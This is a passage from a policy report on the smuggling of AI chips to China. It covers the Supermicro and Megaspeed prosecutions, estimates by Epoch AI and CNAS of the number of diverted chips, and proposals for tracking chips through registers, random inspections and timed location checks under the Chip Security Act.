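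Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. He cited government sources, and the figure has not been tested in court. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors, minus losses in assembly. Each processor is weaker than an H100, but together they might rival the total in Epoch's smuggling estimate, which does not include them. A customs officer could hardly have noticed, because the deception was about whose design TSMC was making. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that large advanced chips needed a licence unless a trusted designer or packaging firm vouched for them.

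Chinese companies can rent controlled chips in data centres abroad without moving any hardware. Their engineers send data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and download the finished model. American export controls mainly govern where chips go. According to Epoch, US rules generally permit such rentals, subject to restrictions on certain uses and screening against sanctions lists. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that American lawmakers are still concerned about them.

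Because rental is legal, smuggling is also harder to prove. A cloud company in Singapore can buy thousands of chips and serve mostly Chinese customers without breaking any rule, so investigators have to show that the chips left Singapore. A smuggler can explain a very large order by setting up as a cloud company.

### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets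 out the allegations but does not name Supermicro.

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its premises in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China, which nobody had a licence for. The group allegedly used encrypted messages to settle how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them.

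To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Supermicro false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Two of the defendants worked for Supermicro, whereas Bruchhausen's pass-through companies had to deceive manufacturers from outside.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an article based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is said to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought. The staff were right to ask about space, since a firm that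 really uses thousands of servers needs buildings and electricity for them.

The auditors also wanted to see the machines, so, prosecutors say, the group filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025, and the group allegedly reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors came, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

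In 2004 GAO criticised Commerce for accepting some checks in which no inspector saw the goods. In this case, the fraud could still have fooled an inspector who went to the warehouse and compared the serial numbers, but switching on a server would have exposed it. Some current proposals would have chips report their own location.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department expressly traces at least $510 million worth to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted. Prosecutors also allege, in a passage of the indictment that Epoch quotes, that Company-1 could not store or use what it was buying and that "most" of the servers went to China, which implies more than $1.25 billion worth. At the average price in Epoch's figures, the full sales came to about 80,000 chips and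 the $510 million to about 16,000.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea, which was part of a deal with prosecutors, makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it is not a finding against Liaw or Chang.

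### Shao and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March charges with a new indictment. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the case against Liaw and Chang. It alleges that the three diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers.

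Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company that the indictment links to Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors say he paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. One of these companies makes components for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is a fugitive too, so the claims about him may not be tested in court for a long time.

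The indictment also describes what happened after Supermicro tried to stop dealing with Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises the messages that prosecutors quote. The site uses AI tools to write its stories, so its details deserve some caution until the trial. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Prosecutors say Liaw responded by asking Sun to put Shao's order, for over 1,000 servers, through a Japanese company. He allegedly named Megaspeed as the real buyer in a text. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June, but prosecutors say Liaw was urging Shao in July to order another 256 servers quickly.

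If this is true, the hold kept Megaspeed's name off orders but did little else. Richard Mueller evaded the American denial list in the same way.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". Suspicion of the company began before the indictment, with a count of its hardware. Epoch quotes investigative reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than the reported imports. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so the count does not show that they were in China.

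### Smaller cases, and firmer ones

The cases with the clearest outcomes are much smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 chips in that case as having reached China.

Janford Realtor was a Florida company that, prosecutors say, never did any real-estate business. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in the case against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Epoch attributes 400 A100s to the case, or only 126 H100-equivalents. Agents stopped later shipments of more powerful chips. The charges are allegations, whereas Hao Global admitted the facts in its case.

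In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro staff, over 130 B300 servers bound for China (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). That autumn, American prosecutors accused a California man of sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Epoch's estimate dates from April 2026 and covers only the period to the end of 2025, so it could not account for either case.

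### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

The written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more careful. Huang says he believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. He also says he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He adds that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone, and that Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and deployed software to help detect it. His statements about what Nvidia believed could be true even if its customers diverted a great many chips, and they leave open the harder question of whether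 the company should have known.

Huang also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That description fits Company-1 fairly well. Nvidia sold chips that ended up in Supermicro's servers, Supermicro sold the servers to Company-1, and Company-1 allegedly passed them to brokers. It fits Megaspeed less well, because Epoch found reporting that Megaspeed had bought directly from Nvidia as well as from a server maker called Aivres.

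Senators had another reason to press Huang, who has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive not related to him. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang says he never gave her confidential information. The December indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the scheme. Inquisitr reports that the attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

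### How Epoch reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling chain. The first method starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and chips that might not have reached China. For example, it counted between half and all of Company-1's purchases, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China. Finally, it increased the result to account for undetected smuggling.

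This last step matters most. In simplified form, the calculation is:

total smuggled = detected chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch's median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and its median detection rate is 25 percent. Together, these imply that about 130,000 were detected, after the reductions. If that number is held fixed, halving the detection rate doubles the estimate.

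| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,300,000 |
| 25 percent | 520,000 |
| 60 percent | 217,000 |
| 80 percent | 163,000 |

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch's main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while one of its notes gives 10 to 60. Epoch based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion, about 25 percent of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about a third of which is. It expected smuggled chips to be easier to detect than some other illicit goods because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but the comparison with tax evasion is limited because tax evaders and server brokers hide different things from different people.

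The known cases also vary widely in size. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the 282,000, and Supermicro alone accounts for half. Before the March 2026 indictment, an analyst using the same list and the same 25 percent would have estimated a much lower total. Another case of that size would raise the estimate again, unless the analyst also assumed that a larger share of the smuggling had now been discovered.

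Epoch's second method uses the number of sellers inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal and sellers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. For 2024, Epoch multiplied a range of 38 to 150 sellers by the 204 to 12,000 chips each might handle in a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, which raises the total to around 144,000.

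This calculation is a rough version of a simulation that drew thousands of random values from each range, but it shows the weak point, which is that reporters can't easily tell whether the seller they are talking to moves 200 chips a year or 12,000. Extended to the end of 2025, the second method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch averaged the distributions from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the second method's estimate, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging them raises the middle value. That amount would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. At the top of the interval, China would have obtained more capacity by smuggling than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

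Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That seems slightly too confident, since its interval starts at 290,000 and many of the chips in the alleged cases it relies on may never have reached China.

### The CNAS estimate

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, earlier estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, which are shown here with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

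| | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | same as CNAS | same as CNAS | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on the chips' power than on their number. For 2024, Epoch assumed that more were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were Blackwells, since the Supermicro indictment mentions B200s and the Financial Times had found that B200s were the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

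The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch took its ranges for sellers and sales in that year largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates share the mistake. Epoch's other method, which uses a list of diversion cases, depends less on CNAS and gave the lower of Epoch's two medians.

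### Did Epoch count some chips twice?

Epoch lists Supermicro and Megaspeed separately, at about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different firms with different suppliers. The December indictment weakens the claim that their suppliers differed. It alleges that Liaw and Shao were obtaining Supermicro servers for Megaspeed and its customers.

The two entries may still count different chips. The Supermicro entry covers servers that Company-1 bought, while the Megaspeed entry covers chips that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find. A chip appears in both only if Company-1 bought it and Megaspeed then imported it under its own name. The alleged scheme kept Megaspeed's name off the orders, and servers that went straight to China under another company's name would not normally appear among Megaspeed's imports.

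The dates also suggest that Company-1 was not just another name for Megaspeed. Supermicro had put its hold on Megaspeed by the end of February 2025, yet it sold Company-1 more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers that spring. Some overlap is still possible, because Company-1 could have resold servers to Megaspeed in Southeast Asia.

At worst, all of Megaspeed's missing chips are also counted in the Supermicro entry. Removing the duplicates would cut the alleged total by two-fifths, from 282,000 to about 171,000. Epoch's final estimate would fall by less, because Epoch had already discounted the Megaspeed entry heavily and its second method uses neither case.

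The indictment could also raise the estimate. Epoch had allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, which would be less plausible if prosecutors can prove that Shao was sending servers to China for Megaspeed. If the Japanese company did order 1,000 servers, with the usual eight chips each, both entries probably omit those 8,000 chips.

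## Can chips be tracked better than Cold War goods were?

Chips can be tracked better in one respect. Unlike a Cold War crystal puller or milling machine, a working AI chip can send a signed reply over the internet, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Inspectors can also check a random sample of chips against a list of serial numbers. But both methods mainly show where a chip is, and a company can keep its chips where it promised while hiding who uses them. In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on a tracking requirement, and Nvidia's location software was still optional.

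### Where, who and what for

CoCom's paperwork ended when the goods arrived. After that, officials relied on the buyer's promise, trade statistics or an occasional visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three questions officials would still want answered after delivery: where the chip is, who controls it, and what it is used for. It describes ten methods for answering them, which Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce in about a year.

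| Question | Method | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Tracing a sample of chips through shipping papers | Low |
| | Visiting the data centre | High |
| | Fixed cameras | Medium |
| | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium |
| | Asking the owner to send in a chip chosen at random | High |
| | Timing the chip's reply to a known server | High |
| Who controls it? | Detailed checks on the customer | Medium |
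| | Audits of those checks | Medium |
| What is it for? | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low |
| | Auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not test results. "High" is meant for methods that even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find difficult to evade. That rating seems generous for site visits, since prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants prepared replica servers for one. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect any single method to be enough on its own. They would use timed replies as a constant first check, follow up anything odd by video, and keep visits for the riskiest exports.

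The Toshiba machines show why it helps to check where goods are separately from what they are used for. The export papers correctly listed Leningrad as the destination, so a check on the city would have found nothing wrong, even though the machines were cutting propellers in a naval shipyard.

### A register of chips and owners

CoCom officials struggled to match documents that described the same goods in different words. Every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier from the factory. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers register each sale with BIS under that identifier and report second-hand sales and any lost or destroyed chips. BIS would then have a list of who was supposed to hold each chip.

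Such a list would have defeated the trick that the German delegate described in 1958, in which a trader used one genuine certificate to cover a second, identical purchase. The second batch would have had different numbers. The list would also have let an inspector ask by number for the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites.

BIS already holds part of this information. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, but according to Avellar and Grunewald the filings show what a customer has received over time, not what it has now. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but BIS requires them, along with reports twice a year, from foreign data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme.

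A register depends on owners to report truthfully. Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case, could have registered itself as the owner of every server it allegedly passed on, and the register would have appeared accurate until someone inspected the machines. Small resellers would also be hard to track. Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders, or through a few large distributors that sell to many small firms around the world. Keeping the register accurate for those firms would require help from foreign governments, some of which may not give it.

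A shared register could still make it harder for a seller to plead ignorance, by showing that its customer could not account for earlier purchases. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know that it means to divert the chips. Under BIS's guidance, exporters must also look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information.

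### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can't look at every server, but they don't need to. Suppose a company should have N servers, M of them are missing, and an inspector picks n at random from the register. The chance that at least one of the missing servers is in the sample is:

P = 1 − [(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … ], with n fractions inside the brackets

If 50 of 1,000 servers are missing, the first server picked at random has a 950/1,000 chance of being present. If it is present, the second has a 949/999 chance, and so on. Multiplying 50 of these fractions gives about 0.07, so a random sample of 50 has about a 93 percent chance of including a missing server.

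| Servers inspected, out of 1,000 | 10 missing | 50 missing | 500 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | over 99% |
| 50 | 40% | 93% | over 99% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 5 percent of a company's servers are missing, checking a sample of fewer than 60 gives a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the company owns 1,000 or 100,000. Large diversions should therefore take few checks to detect. If half of Company-1's servers had gone to China, checking ten would almost certainly have revealed it.

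The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the servers and recognises a fake. If replicas fool the inspector nine times out of ten, the chance of discovery in that last example falls from over 99 percent to about 40 percent. If they fool the inspector every time, a larger sample does not help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering. They also recommend checking the identity of whoever shows the inspectors round, because the indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The surest test is to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in key, which a relabelled fake would not have.

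An inspector's visit would have disproved Anatoli Maluta's story about an Arizona factory. It would be less useful against a company that still has all its chips but secretly lets a barred customer use them. Inspectors also tend to see only the places they have been told about. Avellar and Grunewald point to the nuclear inspectors who checked Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s and missed its secret weapons programme.

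Whether companies know about audits in advance also matters. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill before Congress lists "periodic" audits and does not require random ones, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is a good one. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits without guaranteeing them.

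Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed this idea, and Avellar and Grunewald develop it. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to hand the chip to a courier, addressed to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. The short deadline makes it harder for an owner to bring a chip back from another country in time.

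Taking chips out of service need not be very disruptive, because data centres already do it when chips fail. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. The larger burden would fall on the embassies, which would need secure storage and people who can tell a genuine chip from a replica or from a different chip carrying its number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

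It costs even less for an auditor to check by live video, directing an employee with a camera to a particular rack and asking them to hold up a code in front of it. This would have been useful in 2003, when American inspectors accepted thermal cameras in Russia without seeing them. Video is less secure than a visit because AI can now generate convincing live footage.

### Timing a reply

The best-known technical proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group where Grunewald works. The proposal uses "landmark" servers whose locations are known. A landmark sends a chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The operator checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

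Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland.

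The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables bend and equipment along the route adds delay. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves little, because the chip might be in China or the network might just be busy. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* warns that congestion could cause a considerable number of false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest result removes many of them.

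Replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users near a border may need unusually high accuracy. For example, a server in Hanoi, about 140 km from China, could rule China out only if the chip's reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for ordinary network delays.

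Satellite navigation would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls.

Timed replies would have seriously hindered the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, because a server in China could not have answered a landmark in Southeast Asia quickly enough and a dummy server could not have answered at all. But a chip cannot reply until someone installs and connects it. The method could not locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, just as it could not have located Richard Mueller's VAX computers in the port of Hamburg. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet permanently. Officials would need a register of chips and a deadline for replies before they could treat a missing reply as a warning.

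Determined buyers might also distort the measurement. If officials set the limit by typical internet speeds instead of the physical maximum, an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. They might also take control of a landmark, or extract a chip's key and use it elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. They matched chips correctly up to 100 percent of the time, though only in small-scale tests.

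Researchers disagree about how soon this could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald estimate about a year and report that a rudimentary version already works on the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and calls the method relatively imprecise. The shorter estimate looks more realistic for a check that only has to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, especially since Nvidia has now built something similar.

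### The hidden customer

None of this identifies who is using the chip. For that, exporters rely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In an ordinary check, the exporter mostly collects a company's name, address, accounts and declared owners. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the exporter also trace the real owners, directors and subsidiaries, compare them with the government's lists of barred parties, and ask where the chips will be and what they are for. Commercial software can do much of the searching, but it only finds connections that are in its data.

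A search of this kind might have linked Mueller to Deutsche Integrated Time. It might also have made a supplier ask why Janford Realtor, a supposed property company, wanted A100s. It would have worked less well on Company-1, which was a real firm with alleged help from inside Supermicro. The search also comes before the sale, and CNAS (2025) argues that officials have to monitor approved customers continuously because a single check can't show what a buyer does later.

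Independent auditors could test whether exporters did their checks properly. BIS would have to choose or accredit those auditors itself, to keep out the kind of "friendly" auditor alleged in the Supermicro case.

The use of a chip is the hardest thing to verify. An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its business, and might wonder why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips, but a front company can choose a business that explains the order. A cloud company's records say more. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for how much computing a customer has done:

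total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of their peak for 30 days, complete about 10²⁴ operations. That total is enough to tell whether a customer has exceeded a limit, if one exists, but not whether the customer was training a translation program or a weapons model. American officials had the same difficulty with the Cyber 172 in China, even with a technician on site. A customer can also divide the work among several cloud companies, and some dangerous uses may not need much computing.

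These audits matter mostly for the future, because US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia through the cloud, the chip would pass even a perfect location check, because it is where it should be.

### Objections from Nvidia and its customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may be less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the representatives put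 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account. Foster has a stake in how the conversation is reported because he wants the bill to pass.

Nvidia's public actions support him. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report, said the location feature would use time delays, much as IAPS had proposed. However, customers choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler would not install it. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia presented the software mainly as a tool for managing equipment, not as a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely.

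Cost is the weakest objection, at least for timed replies. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Both sums are tiny compared with the price of the Supermicro servers.

Trust is a more serious problem. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned the company about hidden access to its chips, and Nvidia denies building any. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts think a location check need not make a chip less secure. A timed reply contains nothing about the customer's data or programs. But a government register of where every chip is and who uses it would reveal much about a foreign company's business, and some countries have laws about sending such information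 abroad.

Supporters reply that the bill already deals with kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. This is an overstatement, because the clause only says that the bill may not be read as directing the government to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area. The government could still require one if another law gave it that power. Customers also have some reason to wonder whether remote locking will follow, since the IAPS proposal mentions that regulators might one day use it on chips that turn up in forbidden places.

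A foreign customer who dislikes tracking could buy from another supplier, much as manufacturers in the 1980s could design their products without American parts. The usual answer is to offer buyers something in return. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS apply lighter controls to chips with security features, and the original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that partner countries could receive larger shipments with less delay. Such offers might persuade an honest data centre in Malaysia, but they depend on Washington relaxing the rules once tracking is in place.

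### The bill, and who would enforce it

Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

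The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill includes language from the Chip Security Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it would make businesses track their chips and that the House could vote that week. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted there, the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. If he is right about remote access, the bill would close the largest legal gap in the present rules. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

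The fullest version of the tracking rules is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which a Michigan congressman offered for the House defence bill in June. The December negotiators were free to change it. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that go abroad. The department could choose between three main kinds, or approve others:

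- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements by an American-run company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server.

These differ greatly. The second is a signed promise, like an end-user certificate, although an American company that lies is much easier to prosecute than a foreign dealer was. The amendment allows but doesn't require the department to keep a register of chips, their locations and their users. It doesn't direct officials to demand physical changes to the hardware. The department could waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign ones.

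The amendment makes an exception for chips inside the United States, where Werner Bruchhausen's agents bought their goods. A smuggler today could do the same, unless manufacturers put the tracking software on every chip they sell.

Rehman points out that the original bill allowed 180 days instead of a year. If the president signs the bill this December, the first requirements may not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman recommends that Commerce act well before its deadlines.

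BIS, a small agency, would have to act on what the tracking found. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written before the latest budget request, put BIS's staff at fewer than 600 and its budget at just under $200 million a year to cover dual-use exports of every kind to every country. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little, and they also criticize the agency's outdated technology.

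This is why they want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Timed replies could help BIS decide where to send the inspectors it has. They would also raise a steady stream of alarms, many with innocent causes, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Nobody at the Commerce Department investigated the anonymous letters about Bruchhausen. More recently, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that smuggling American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

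## How far does the comparison between the Soviet Union and China hold?

The comparison holds best for evasion and disputes among allies, and least well for the target countries themselves. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips more completely than they did most CoCom goods, and chips lose value faster than machine tools. Both differences help the controls. But Chinese firms are much better than Soviet factories were at using and replacing foreign technology, China can retaliate, and no committee coordinates the suppliers as CoCom did.

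### What people take CoCom to have shown

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons: control lists grow, controlled goods leak, and allies quarrel over enforcement. They expect these problems to be worse with China, which can make good use of what it obtains.

Lind and Mastanduno make their claim about lists in reply to the Biden administration, which promised a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence". They give several reasons why such a yard expands. Civilian technology also helps armies, so officials struggle to decide where to stop. Governments also use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. For example, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington added six aerospace firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology.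 A former Biden official told them that keeping the yard small was a daily struggle.

Control lists face pressure to grow, but they also shrink. CoCom's main list shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958. In May 2025 President Trump scrapped Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. That summer his administration lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and American chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals, and it has since allowed sales of the H200.

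Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom broadly worked. To make today's controls work too, they recommend joint enforcement and a way to track goods after they leave the factory. They quote Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, who compared controls by one country to "damming half the river". Despite their favorable verdict on CoCom, they advise modest expectations, because it operated in nearly ideal conditions and still leaked.

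Defenders of the chip controls set a lower standard for success. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that controls "don't have to be leak-proof to work" and that they succeed if they make China's progress slower and more expensive. The historian Chris Miller gives a more qualified defence in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He thinks that limits on chipmaking machines have greatly slowed China's chip industry, but that limits on the chips themselves have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese AI models.

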